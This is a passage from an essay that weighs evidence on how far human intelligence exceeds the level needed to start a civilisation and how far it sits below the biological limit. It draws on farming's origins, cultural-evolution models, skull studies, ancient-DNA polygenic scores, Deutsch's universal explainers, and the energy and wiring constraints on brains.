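The Natufians provide a partial test. They gave up village life when the Younger Dryas brought an unstable climate, and people in the region began to domesticate the same plants once it ended. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so Richerson and colleagues think the instability mattered in its own right.

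An older theory holds that the human population grew slowly until hunting and gathering could no longer feed everyone. The paper tests this with the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the population density, *K* is the density the land can support, and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If a population starts at 1% of *K* and *r* is 1% a year, it reaches 99% of *K* in about 920 years. People would therefore have run short of food many times over before the Holocene, so crowding alone cannot explain why farming started when it did.

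A good climate was not enough to start farming. The people of California and Australia had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. In Japan, the Jomon people lived in settled villages and used large amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but sophisticated farming came only with rice from the mainland about 2,500 years ago. All these people belonged to the same species as the first farmers and lived in the same stable Holocene climate. Local conditions and customs can evidently delay farming by thousands of years even when intelligence and climate both allow it.

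The previous warm period is as much of a problem for this paper as for Reay. Richerson and colleagues think the people of that time were "very likely" not yet capable of farming, either mentally or culturally, since archaeologists have found none of the tools that intensive plant gathering would need. The climate may also have been worse than ours. Antarctic ice suggests that the last four warm periods each had a short peak of warmth, not a long plateau like the Holocene. But other records show a steady climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene has lasted.

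The climate explanation is therefore strong for the last 30,000 years or so of the glacial period and weak before that. It counts against Bostrom's view that brain power was the main limit on the development of civilisation, but only for that period. A lack of intelligence could still explain most of the 300,000 years.

### How many people learn from one another

People 130,000 years ago might also have had modern brains but too little accumulated knowledge. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (2012) gives this explanation for a later change, the burst of cave art, ornaments and long-distance exchange in western Europe about 45,000 years ago. It attributes the change to how many people were in contact and how they were connected, and treats an improvement in their brains as unlikely.

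The anthropologist Joseph Henrich expressed the idea as a mathematical model. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania lost some of their tools and skills after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying usually goes wrong to some extent, and a typical learner falls short by an amount α. But results vary, with a spread of β, so a few learners do better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

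−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger population is more likely to produce someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. Below a certain size, copying errors outweigh this benefit and the skill declines. The break-even population is *e*<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>. If α is eight times β, for example, a skill needs about 1,670 learners to survive. A harder skill that raises the ratio to nine needs about 4,550.

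Henrich's model holds inborn ability constant and explains the losses by population alone. But it also implies that greater ability can make up for a smaller population, and the reverse. A species that copies a little more accurately has a lower α and needs far fewer learners. The intelligence needed to accumulate technology would then depend on how many individuals can learn from one another, and would be higher for a species living in small, scattered groups.

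Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) turned this into a computer simulation of many groups, with people moving between them. Skills accumulated better where groups were denser or exchanged more members. They concluded from genetic estimates of past populations that modern behaviour appeared at about the same population density in sub-Saharan Africa and, much later, in Europe. This would explain the different dates without any change in the brain.

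Both models make strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how good learners are at choosing whom to copy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested the models with more cautious assumptions that seemed equally reasonable. Henrich's results largely held up, but those of Powell, Shennan and Thomas did not. The general link between population and skill is therefore better supported than its use to explain the appearance of modern behaviour.

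An improvement in the brain cannot easily explain one pattern in the archaeological record. Signs of modern behaviour appear at several African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanish between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and return later. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) points out that an inherited improvement around 100,000 years ago could explain why these signs first appeared but not why they vanished. A group that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours could lose such skills, though the paper finds neither of the two prevailing explanations for the faster cultural change of this period very convincing.

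Climate also explains part of population's effect. If populations fill the available land within a thousand years or so, as the logistic calculation suggests, the populations of the glacial period were small because people could get little food from the land.

### Neanderthals and shrinking brains

Skull sizes offer a rough check on whether intelligence kept rising during the long wait for civilisation. Neanderthals are the usual example of large brains without a civilisation, but whether their brains were larger on average than those of *Homo sapiens* depends on which skulls we count. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,415 ml for all Neanderthals and 1,567 ml for a group of ten that includes the later ones. The average for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the late glacial period is 1,499 ml, which is between the two Neanderthal averages.

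We can't tell from Neanderthals' skulls whether they were as intelligent as we are. If they were about as intelligent, their failure to start a civilisation suggests that something else was missing, perhaps larger populations or a more favourable climate. If they were less intelligent, then brains of the same size can differ greatly in ability.

Our own brains may have shrunk since then. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected 985 measurements of skulls from the last ten million years to find when the trend in brain size changed. They found that brain growth sped up 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink sharply only about 3,000 years ago. At the estimated rate, brains would lose about 11% of their size over 3,000 years. The researchers suggest that sharing knowledge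 and making decisions in groups allowed people to manage with smaller brains, and they compare this with brain evolution in ants.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected to the sample. More than half of the skulls dated from the last 100 years, while only 23, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, covered the crucial period from 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. Societies also became complex at different times in different places, so it makes little sense to test against a single worldwide date. When they replaced the skulls with an average for each century, they found no significant change in brain size over either the last 30,000 or the last 300,000 years.

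DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in 2023 in *Human brains have shrunk*. They accepted that the sample leaned heavily towards recent people and added some skulls from the missing period. They rejected the averaging, because it gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. When they grouped the skulls by geological period instead, the decrease was significant. They also listed 19 earlier studies that reported a decrease, by 8.5% on average. In one of these, which used more than 14,000 skulls, most of the loss came in the last 3,000 years.

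Given the many earlier studies, human brains probably shrank, but when they shrank is much less certain. If they shrank by about a tenth while people were inventing writing, mathematics and machinery, brain size is a poor guide to what a society can achieve.

More important for the timing argument, neither side found that brains grew. The 2021 paper shows brain size holding steady for most of the last 100,000 years, and Villmoare and Grabowski describe it as stable for 300,000. If intelligence levelled off too, that plateau would undermine the timing argument, which assumes a steady rise. Such a rise is easier to see over millions of years. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mostly within species, not in jumps from one species to the next, and faster in more recent lineages. Even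 so, *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (2026) reports that the changing shape of the braincase fits random drift or long periods of stability better than steady selection in one direction.

### Dolphins, octopuses and crows

Other clever animals show what a species may need besides intelligence to start a civilisation. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a LessWrong post about how easily intelligence evolves, discusses octopuses and dolphins. Octopus intelligence evolved separately from ours, while the last common ancestor of dolphins and humans was a small mammal that lived among the dinosaurs. The post concludes that evolution can reach the dolphin's level of intelligence fairly easily.

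Readers of the post pointed out obstacles that have little to do with intelligence. Dolphins live in groups and could learn from one another, but they have no limb for fine work, so they could not build complex tools. Octopuses have eight flexible arms but live mostly alone and die after breeding, so they cannot teach their young. Both live in water, where they cannot light the fires people used to make pottery and metal.

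Crows and other corvids avoid some of these problems. They live on land, many are social, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and leaves. But a crow has to do this work with its beak, and a flying animal cannot carry much.

This comparison has limits, because all these animals are probably also much less intelligent than humans, and that alone might explain their lack of technology. Hands, life on land and social learning may explain why humans were the first to start a civilisation, but not why they took so long, since our ancestors had all three long before they farmed. A more intelligent species in the sea might never have started a civilisation, so the first species to start one need not have been the first with enough intelligence to do so.

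### How much a long delay would change

If brain volume grew steadily, as in the earlier example, a delay of 30,000 years would add only 9 cm³, and a delay of 100,000 years, about the length of the last glacial period, would add 30 cm³. That is a short time compared with how long human brains took to evolve, so humans might still be close to the threshold even if climate blocked civilisation throughout the last glacial period.

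The delay could have been much longer. If earlier warm periods were too brief or unstable for farming, as the Antarctic ice suggests, climate was an obstacle for at least 420,000 years, since before our species existed. At the same rate, that adds 126 cm³ of brain volume, about 10% of the volume at the threshold. Some earlier human species might then have been able to start a civilisation in a climate like ours, with enough neighbours to learn from. Nobody can test this directly, because no such species lived through a long, stable warm period in large numbers.

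Humans may therefore exceed the selection threshold by more than Bostrom's remark suggests, although the margin could still be small if people became capable of farming only late in the last glacial period. Evidence for a long delay would lower our estimate of the threshold, but it would not change how intelligent humans are or how far they are from the biological and physical ceilings.

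## Two arguments that the threshold is also near the maximum

James Miles and the physicist David Deutsch each give a reason to doubt that a species only just able to start a civilisation is far below the biological ceiling on intelligence. Miles thinks that civilisation depends on culture, which ends natural selection for intelligence. Deutsch thinks that humans can already create explanations of any kind, so there is no higher kind of mind.

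### How culture might end selection for intelligence

Miles starts by observing that chimpanzees and bonobos rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Miles thinks this is because clever animals are good at cheating one another, and small groups leave less room for cheating. Naked mole-rats form colonies of up to three hundred, but they are extremely inbred, and the queen usually attacks any rival. Yet humans cooperate with thousands of unrelated people. Miles thinks advanced thought needs groups of this size, because writing, scholarship and learning across generations all depend on a complex division of labour.

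The argument has five steps:

1. In animals without language, the need to keep groups stable holds intelligence at a low level.
2. Very rarely, a species evolves a brain complex enough for language and shared concepts. Miles counts one such species out of more than a billion.
3. Shared concepts let groups grow enormously, and the bonds within them become cultural instead of genetic.
4. Natural selection then has nothing left to act on.
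5. Selection for intelligence stops, so the species stays at the level it had reached when culture took over.

These steps would be the same on any planet, so Miles expects every civilised species to stay near our level of intelligence, however long it lasts. Its technology could still be far ahead of ours.

The second step comes from the theory of "major transitions" in evolution that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in 1995. They listed eight changes in how living things store and pass on information, including the move from simple to complex cells, the origin of sexual reproduction and, last, the change from primate societies to human ones through language. To explain why intelligence stays low in the first step, Miles also borrows Maynard Smith's idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once everyone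 has adopted it.

The halt in selection is Miles's own addition, and it fits badly with the theory. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes the major transitions as changes that opened new possibilities for evolution. For example, once genes were joined in chromosomes, organisms could evolve networks of genes that separately copied genes could not have formed. If language was a transition of this kind, we would expect it to change the direction of human evolution rather than stop it.

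Biologists also dispute whether language belongs on the list. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the criticism that a major transition should join independent individuals into a larger one, as when a bacterium and its host became a single complex cell. Language did not do this, because people who talk to each other still have their own children, so selection between individuals can continue.

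### Did selection stop?

Natural selection can work without genes holding the group together, as long as individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many surviving children they have. Two readers argued similarly in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that more intelligent people may still find it easier to attract a mate. One of them, Paul Buckingham, also mentioned the Flynn effect, a rise of about 30 points in average IQ scores over the last century.

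The Flynn effect is poor evidence of selection, because a century is only about four generations. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Hsu (2014) attributes the effect mainly to more schooling and better living conditions. Average height in Europe rose by a similar amount, relative to its spread, as diets improved.

Culture can also create new selection pressures. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on when people could improve on their evolved bodies and minds, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give the example of milk. Once people kept dairy animals, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the ability has spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years.

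Ancient DNA allows a more direct test for intelligence. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. An earlier version, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), included 8,433 ancient people.

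Migration changes how common a genetic variant is, even without selection. The researchers therefore measured how closely the people in the sample were related to each other. For each variant, they tested whether knowing when a person lived helped to predict its frequency after accounting for relatedness. They counted a steady trend that relatedness could not explain as evidence of selection, and found such trends at 479 places in the genome.

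Test performance depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so for this the researchers used a *polygenic score*. It adds up the variants a person carries and weights each by how strongly it goes with the trait in people today:

score = sum of (copies of each variant × its estimated effect)

The average score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

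This is a serious problem for Miles, because people had language throughout this period and lived in cities for much of it. Even if selection stopped 2,000 years ago, as Miles could argue, city-states were already about 3,000 years old by then. Akbari and colleagues also mention evidence that selection in Iceland over the past century lowered the score for schooling, so selection can still act on these variants, though not always in the same direction. Bostrom and Sandberg note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. A weaker version of Miles's claim therefore still holds, which is that natural selection won't necessarily keep making a civilised species more intelligent.

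### What polygenic scores can show

The rise of 0.74 standard deviations is measured against the spread of the scores, and a score predicts only part of the variation in test results. If it predicted 10% of that variation, one standard deviation of score would correspond to √0.1, or 0.32, standard deviations of IQ, and the rise would be worth about 3.5 IQ points rather than 11. Variants missing from the score could make the true change larger or smaller.

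The score might also track ancestry or upbringing instead of biology. The score for height, for example, seemed to change dramatically over time, but the trend disappeared when the researchers corrected for relatedness.

They ran two more checks on the score for schooling, for which they had the most data. The trend remained when they took the variants' effects from studies in East Asia, where population history is unrelated to Europe's. It also remained, but was much weaker, when they used studies of families, which can separate a variant's effect on the person who carries it from its effect through the parents' behaviour. Three tests using the family studies gave *p*-values between 0.016 and 0.029, which would not meet the main study's strict standard.

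Even a real trend is hard to interpret. Nobody took intelligence tests 8,000 years ago, and for most of the period nobody could read. The variants that go with higher test scores also tend to go with less body fat and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism rather than intelligence. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the score for brain volume, which fits the evidence that skulls did not grow. Their data also come from only one part of the world.

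The study is therefore good evidence that selection continued on variants that are now associated with test performance, and much weaker evidence that people became more intelligent. Continued selection is enough to undermine Miles's fourth step.

### How far breeding could go

If natural selection for intelligence had stopped, that would limit what evolution produces unaided, but people could still change their genes in other ways. Hsu compares this with farming, where breeding has raised egg laying from about one a month in wild chickens to almost one a day in modern hens. In an experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, breeders have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ in oil content by about 32 times the original standard deviation. A species with advanced technology could presumably select or edit its own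 genes, so Miles's prediction about aliens would hold only for species that chose not to.

Hsu argues that intelligence has similar room to increase, because it depends on so many variants that nobody has ever had nearly all the favourable ones. In a simplified example, a trait depends on 100 places in the genome. Each place has a "plus" or a "minus" version, the two are equally common, and every plus adds one point. The average person scores 50, and the standard deviation is √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5, so about 95% of people score between 40 and 60. Someone with all 100 plus versions would be 10 standard deviations above the average. The chance of this happening naturally is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so nobody would ever have seen such a person, even though half the population carries each of the variants needed.

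More generally, if there are *N* places and the minus version has frequency *p* at each, replacing every minus with a plus raises the average person by

*Np* / √(*Np*(1 − *p*)) = √(*Np*/(1 − *p*)) standard deviations.

Hsu estimates *N* at about 10,000 and uses a *p* of 0.1 in one example. With these values, the average person has 1,000 minus versions, the standard deviation is 30, and the maximum is about 33 standard deviations above the average. Hsu's better-known figure of about 100 standard deviations ignores the variants' frequencies and corresponds to a *p* of one half. Both figures are far above Hsu's estimate for John von Neumann, which is perhaps 6 standard deviations above the average.

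The estimate of 10,000 variants is shaky because it comes from noisy genetic data on several thousand people. Pairs of people whose scores were one standard deviation further apart seemed to differ at about 40 more places in the genome, but the random noise in the measurement was equivalent to 50 to 100 places. Hsu treats the result mainly as an upper bound, since a much larger number of variants would have been detectable despite the noise. The argument does not depend heavily on the number, because even with only 1,000 variants the maximum would be more than 10 standard deviations above the average.

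### Whether the effects keep adding up

All these figures depend on the assumption that the effects of different variants add together. Hsu has good evidence that they roughly do among living people. For instance, relatives' test scores are similar roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Interactions between rare variants also make little difference to a population, because few people carry any given pair. If two independent variants each have a frequency of 10%, they occur together only 1% of the time.

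But this also means that data on living people reveal little about what would happen if someone had thousands of favourable variants at once. Hsu accepts that genes can interact strongly even when the differences between people look additive.

The question became more pressing in 2025, when *How to Make Superbabies*, a LessWrong post about gene editing, suggested that 300 edits could give someone a greater predisposition to genius than anyone has ever had. This would require genome sequences and IQ scores from a million people. The table compares three invented rules for how favourable variants combine in someone who starts at 100 points on some scale of ability.

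| Effect of each favourable variant | After 5 variants | After 300 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point | 105 | 400 |
| Adds 1% to the current total | 105.1 | 1,979 |
| Closes 1% of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 200 | 104.9 | 195 |

The three rules give nearly the same results after 5 variants but very different results after 300, and the third has a built-in ceiling. The additive model rules out a nearby biological ceiling by assumption, so it isn't evidence against one.

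A reader's comment on *How to Make Superbabies* describes one way the effects of genetic variants could stop being additive. Genes may set various quantities in the brain, each of which works best at a middle value. If a quantity is too low in most people, one variant that raises it will help, but many such variants together could push it far past the best value.

The farming examples partly answer this, since breeders have gone far outside the original range without the gains collapsing. But they worked over many generations and could discard plants and animals that failed. Someone who made hundreds of edits at once couldn't do that. Hens may also be close to a limit on how often they can lay. An egg takes about a day to form, so further breeding can't raise the laying rate much, and nobody could have worked that out from the variation among wild chickens.

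Other statistical objections are about how much any particular edit would achieve. A variant may correlate with high test scores without causing them, perhaps because parents who carry it also provide a better home. Adding such a variant to an embryo would not make the child more intelligent. *Superbabies* notes that experts disagree about how far polygenic scores reflect causal effects. The estimated effects are also likely to be too large, because researchers who pick the most promising variants from thousands of noisy estimates tend to pick ones whose effects were overestimated by chance. These problems make editing less effective than forecast, but they do not show that the biological ceiling is low.

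### Why evolution has not already done it

Greater intelligence might also make other traits worse. *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) quotes the biologist PZ Myers making this objection to Hsu. Myers argues that if 10,000 genes affect intelligence, that is half of all human genes, and many must have other functions. He compares Hsu to a novice designer who adjusts every part of a car for speed alone. Such a car might be fast but not much use for anything else. Hsu's 10,000 refers to genetic variants, many of which could be in or near the same gene, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

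There is some evidence that many of the changes would have few downsides. In Hsu's data, the variants that lowered test scores tended to be rare, as we would expect if they were mildly harmful and selection had been removing them. Replacing a harmful variant need not have any downside. Akbari and colleagues also found an overlap between higher test scores and lower diabetes risk, which suggests that the same variants can be good for both.

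Some genes do involve a trade-off. Bostrom and Sandberg mention one version of the *APOE* gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age but protects against diarrhoea in childhood and may help the young brain develop.

They propose a general test for any supposed improvement, which is to ask why humans have not already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer:

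- **Conditions have changed.** A baby with a larger head was once a danger to its mother, but surgeons can now deliver it by caesarean section. A hungrier brain is less of a burden when food is plentiful. Skills such as arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material also matter far more now than they did to hunter-gatherers.
- **People want different things from what evolution favours.** Someone might value a gift for mathematics even if it brought no extra children, just as people value contraception.
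- **Evolution could not get there.** Cells cannot build silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, for example, so selection cannot gradually remove the organ even if people would be better off without it. And useful mutations spread so slowly that some may not have reached everyone yet.

A moderate increase in human intelligence could pass this test for all three reasons. Hsu's calculation is another example of something evolution could not reach, because a combination with odds of one in 10<sup>30</sup> will not arise by chance. An increase of 33 standard deviations is much harder to defend, because nobody knows what such a brain would be like, and the problems of brain size and energy use that modern life has eased might return. The biological limit on intelligence is probably some way above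 the most intelligent people alive, but genetics gives no reliable estimate of how far.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's argument relies on a result from the theory of computation. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Such a machine is called *universal*. Deutsch extended the idea to quantum computers in 1985, in what the introduction to Deutsch (2019) calls the first full treatment of the subject.

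In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues against the suggestion that aliens might understand things we never could, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. If the aliens only think faster or remember more, he says, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He also rejects the possibility that aliens have a kind of understanding that no amount of speed or memory would give us, because it would mean that part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach.

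Deutsch therefore calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a species either has this ability or lacks it. If starting a civilisation requires it, any species that crosses the selection threshold already has the highest kind of mind there is.

Turing's result does not prove this. A phone is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it can't explain anything without a suitable program. The LessWrong user alanf, who defends Deutsch, agrees that being a universal computer is different from being a universal explainer. Deutsch also needs the claim that human brains already have a way of coming up with any possible explanation. That is a conjecture, and humans' success at science so far is only limited evidence for it.

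Differences between people are another difficulty. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host cited a national survey in which 21–24% of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked Deutsch whether these people could all have invented the theory of quantum computing. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), Deutsch thinks people differ in the knowledge they have acquired and not in intelligence.

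Studies of twins and adopted children are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view. Hsu reports a correlation of 0.77 between the IQs of identical twins who grew up apart, but only 0.05 between unrelated children who grew up in the same family. If differences in IQ came mainly from what children learn at home, we would expect the unrelated children to have more similar IQs. But the twin figure comes from only 87 pairs, and genes seem to matter less where some children grow up in poverty. Deutsch could also answer that genes influence what people become interested in, and so what they learn.

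### What a universal machine can finish

Even if humans are universal explainers, other minds could be far more intelligent. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that Deutsch confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. Two universal computers can run the same programs, but one may be too slow or have too little memory to finish them.

For example, suppose a calculation takes 10<sup>15</sup> steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second finishes it in about 12 days. A person who does one step a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years. Memory can be an even stricter limit. Turing's imaginary machine can use as much memory as it needs, but every real machine has a fixed amount. If a program needs more than that, the machine can't finish it, however long it runs, unless someone adds storage.

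Deutsch answers that people can use computers to supply the missing speed and memory. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replies that using a tool is different from understanding what it does. Einstein's pencil helped him because he could take the important points back into his head and reason with them. If a giant computer simulated a human being down to the smallest physical detail, its builder could know the simulation was accurate without understanding it.

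alanf argues that if people learn to write programs with general intelligence, they will be able to simulate any such mind, so speed and memory will not limit what they can understand. But a person who worked through another mind's thoughts one step at a time might be no better off than a computer chip, which carries out a program without understanding it.

The commenter accepts that extra hardware could become part of someone's mind if it were added slowly and worked smoothly with the brain. That would save Deutsch's claim that humans can come to understand anything, but only by giving them much more speed and memory than any living person has. It would not show that present human intelligence is near the maximum.

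The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. If it means success at reaching goals, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, then a mind that solves in an afternoon what would take us a million years is far more intelligent than we are, even if we could follow every step. Undecidable problems limit all universal computers alike. On other problems, extra speed and memory should help, although the AI researcher François Chollet argues that human intelligence is already close to optimal.

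## What limits the size and speed of a biological brain

A brain could gain speed and memory by growing, by packing its neurons more tightly or by sending signals faster between them. Each of these changes has drawbacks, and reducing one drawback usually makes another worse. In 2011 the science writer Douglas Fox surveyed these drawbacks in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* and concluded that such changes would probably soon run into physical limits. If so, the biological ceiling could be close to the human level, wherever the selection threshold is.

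### Food and heat

The adult human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. Estimates of its power consumption range from 10 to 20 watts. At 20 watts, it needs about 410 kilocalories a day.

Thinking hard adds little to the brain's energy use. According to *The restless brain*, changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to the resting level. A large brain therefore needs a lot of energy day and night, whether or not the species has much use for it.

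*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that a brain's total energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses 20 watts, so each billion neurons use just under 5 kilocalories a day. A rodent brain of the same size would have only about a tenth as many neurons, which is enough to explain why the human brain seems to use so much energy. If people had twice as many neurons and otherwise identical bodies, they would need about 20% more food at rest.

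Whether an animal can get that much food depends partly on how many hours it can spend eating. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) modelled this using ten species of non-human primates. They took the energy an animal gains per hour of foraging to rise with its body mass *M* to the power 0.526. By a common rule, the energy a body needs rises faster, with the power 0.75. The hours of foraging then rise in proportion to

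*M*<sup>0.75</sup> / *M*<sup>0.526</sup> = *M*<sup>0.224</sup>

An animal twice as heavy has to forage for about 17% longer, even with the same number of neurons. A larger body therefore leaves less foraging time to feed a larger brain. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their energy, and they forage for up to eight hours a day. If an ape already foraging for eight hours had three times as many neurons and the same body, it would need 18% more food and would have to forage for nearly nine and a half hours a day.

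The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest and releases more of its calories. In Scientific American, she dates cooking to about 1.5 million years ago. Around that time, brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus*.

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* challenges the model. The ten primates ate mostly plants, while early humans probably ate more meat and fat. The paper instead assumes that foraging efficiency does not depend on body mass:

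daily energy = hours of foraging × energy gained per hour

A species that doubled its energy gain per hour could feed the same brain in half the time, with or without fire. On both accounts, the limit depends on how a species gets its food, so farming has largely removed it. Doubling the human brain would take an extra 410 kilocalories a day, which about two cups of cooked rice would supply.

Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat inside a well-insulated skull, so the brain depends on blood flow for cooling. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a flow of 750 to 1,000 ml a minute. At 20 watts, the brain would warm this blood by only 0.3 to 0.4°C. Sandberg still considers the margin fairly tight, because the blood is already at body temperature when it arrives.

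In *Evolution of the human brain*, a review of what constrains brain size in primates, Hofman (2014) treats blood supply, heat and energy as less serious limits. Blood vessels fill only about 4% of the human brain, and the heart and arteries could evolve to deliver more blood. Hofman cites Cochrane and colleagues (1995), who found that heat and energy alone were unlikely to limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

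### Birth and childhood

Hofman doubts that birth limits the size of the adult brain, because so much growth can happen afterwards. The usual concern is that a bigger head would not fit through the pelvis of an animal that walks upright. But humans already have long childhoods compared with other mammals, and Hofman thinks the adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in how it develops before birth.

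This solution takes time. Over the 2.5 million years in which hominid brains roughly tripled in size, lifespans are thought to have doubled. Individuals that take longer to mature start having children later, so selection will favour a bigger brain only if its benefits outweigh the delay.

The mother's energy supply may limit brain size more tightly than her pelvis does. According to the *maternal energy hypothesis*, brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her offspring's development. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* compares this with two rival hypotheses, one that the animal's own metabolism sets the limit, and another that a species can evolve a larger brain only by reducing the energy used by some other demanding tissue, such as the gut. None of the three works for all mammals, but the maternal hypothesis has good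 support in large-brained apes and humans.

The energy needs of babies may help limit brain size. The brain uses about 65% of a newborn's resting energy according to Scientific American, while Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) puts the figure for infants closer to 50%. If the rest of the body stayed the same, doubling the brain would raise a baby's resting energy needs by 50–65%, compared with 20% for an adult. In the first months, nearly all of that extra energy would have to come from the mother.

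People would have to overcome the two limits in different ways. A caesarean section avoids the constraint of a narrow pelvis but gives the fetus no more energy. Better food for mothers and formula milk for babies might provide more energy, although a mother's body can probably pass on only a limited amount during pregnancy.

### Why larger brains need more wiring

Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and their local connections. White matter consists of long nerve fibres, or *axons*, that connect distant regions. Many have fatty insulation called myelin, which makes signals travel faster.

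Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) compared the two tissues in 59 species of mammals. As Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, report, they found that

white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)<sup>1.23</sup>

A brain with twice as much grey matter therefore has 2.3 times as much white matter, and one with ten times as much grey matter has 17 times as much white matter. The volume of white matter is less than 7% of that of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but approaches 80% in whales and elephants.

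The reason is mostly geometric. The grey matter of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a sheet only 2 to 4 mm thick. Suppose each patch of the sheet sends out a fixed number of fibres of a fixed thickness. The number of fibres then rises with the area of the sheet, *A*. Their length rises with the distance across the white matter, which is proportional to the cube root of its volume, *W*. The volume of white matter is the number of fibres multiplied by their length, so

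*W* ∝ *A* × *W*<sup>1/3</sup>, and therefore *W* ∝ *A*<sup>3/2</sup>

Hofman reports that folded brains roughly follow this relation. The exponent for grey matter *volume* is lower than 3/2 because larger brains also have a thicker cortex, at least among small mammals, so the cortex's volume grows faster than its area.

Hofman used measurements of monkeys, apes and humans to predict how much of a larger primate brain would be white matter:

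| Brain volume | Share that is white matter |
|---|---|
| 100 cm³ (a monkey) | 22% |
| 1,400 cm³ (a human) | about 35% |
| 3,000 cm³ (hypothetical) | 49% |
| 10,000 cm³ (hypothetical) | about 65% |

A large brain cannot connect every part directly to every other. If each of *U* units sent a fibre to each of the others, the brain would need *U*(*U* − 1) fibres. Ten units would need 90 fibres, and a hundred would need 9,900, which is 110 times as many.

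Larger brains avoid this by becoming more modular. Neurons that work together form tightly connected modules, with far fewer long fibres between modules. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others. A signal could therefore, in principle, reach up to a million modules in two steps.

The neurobiologist Mark Changizi tells Scientific American that the many specialised areas of large brains are largely a way of coping with the wiring problem. Biologists long regarded these areas as a sign of intelligence. But a cow's brain has more of them than a mouse's and is more than a hundred times the size, and cows don't seem any cleverer than mice.

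Cutting long connections to save space also seems to reduce ability. Brain scans have shown that people with more direct paths between brain areas tend to have higher IQs. In a study of 29 healthy people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between areas had the best working memory. Both findings are correlations, and the second comes from a small sample.

As brains gain neurons, white matter grows more slowly in primates than in rodents. Werbos and Wack report that it rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.08 in primates and 2.01 in rodents. If the number of neurons doubles, a primate needs about twice as much white matter and a rodent about four times as much. Primates need less partly because their cortex folds, which brings distant regions closer together, and partly because a smaller fraction of their neurons send fibres far away.

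Folding has a limit too, because fibres from inside a fold have to leave through the opening at its base, and more folds mean narrower openings. Prothero and Sundsten calculated in 1984 that the total area of these openings would reach its maximum in a brain of about 2,800 cm³. In a still larger brain, the cortex would keep expanding while the total area through which its fibres reach the rest of the brain shrank.

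### How long a signal takes to cross a brain

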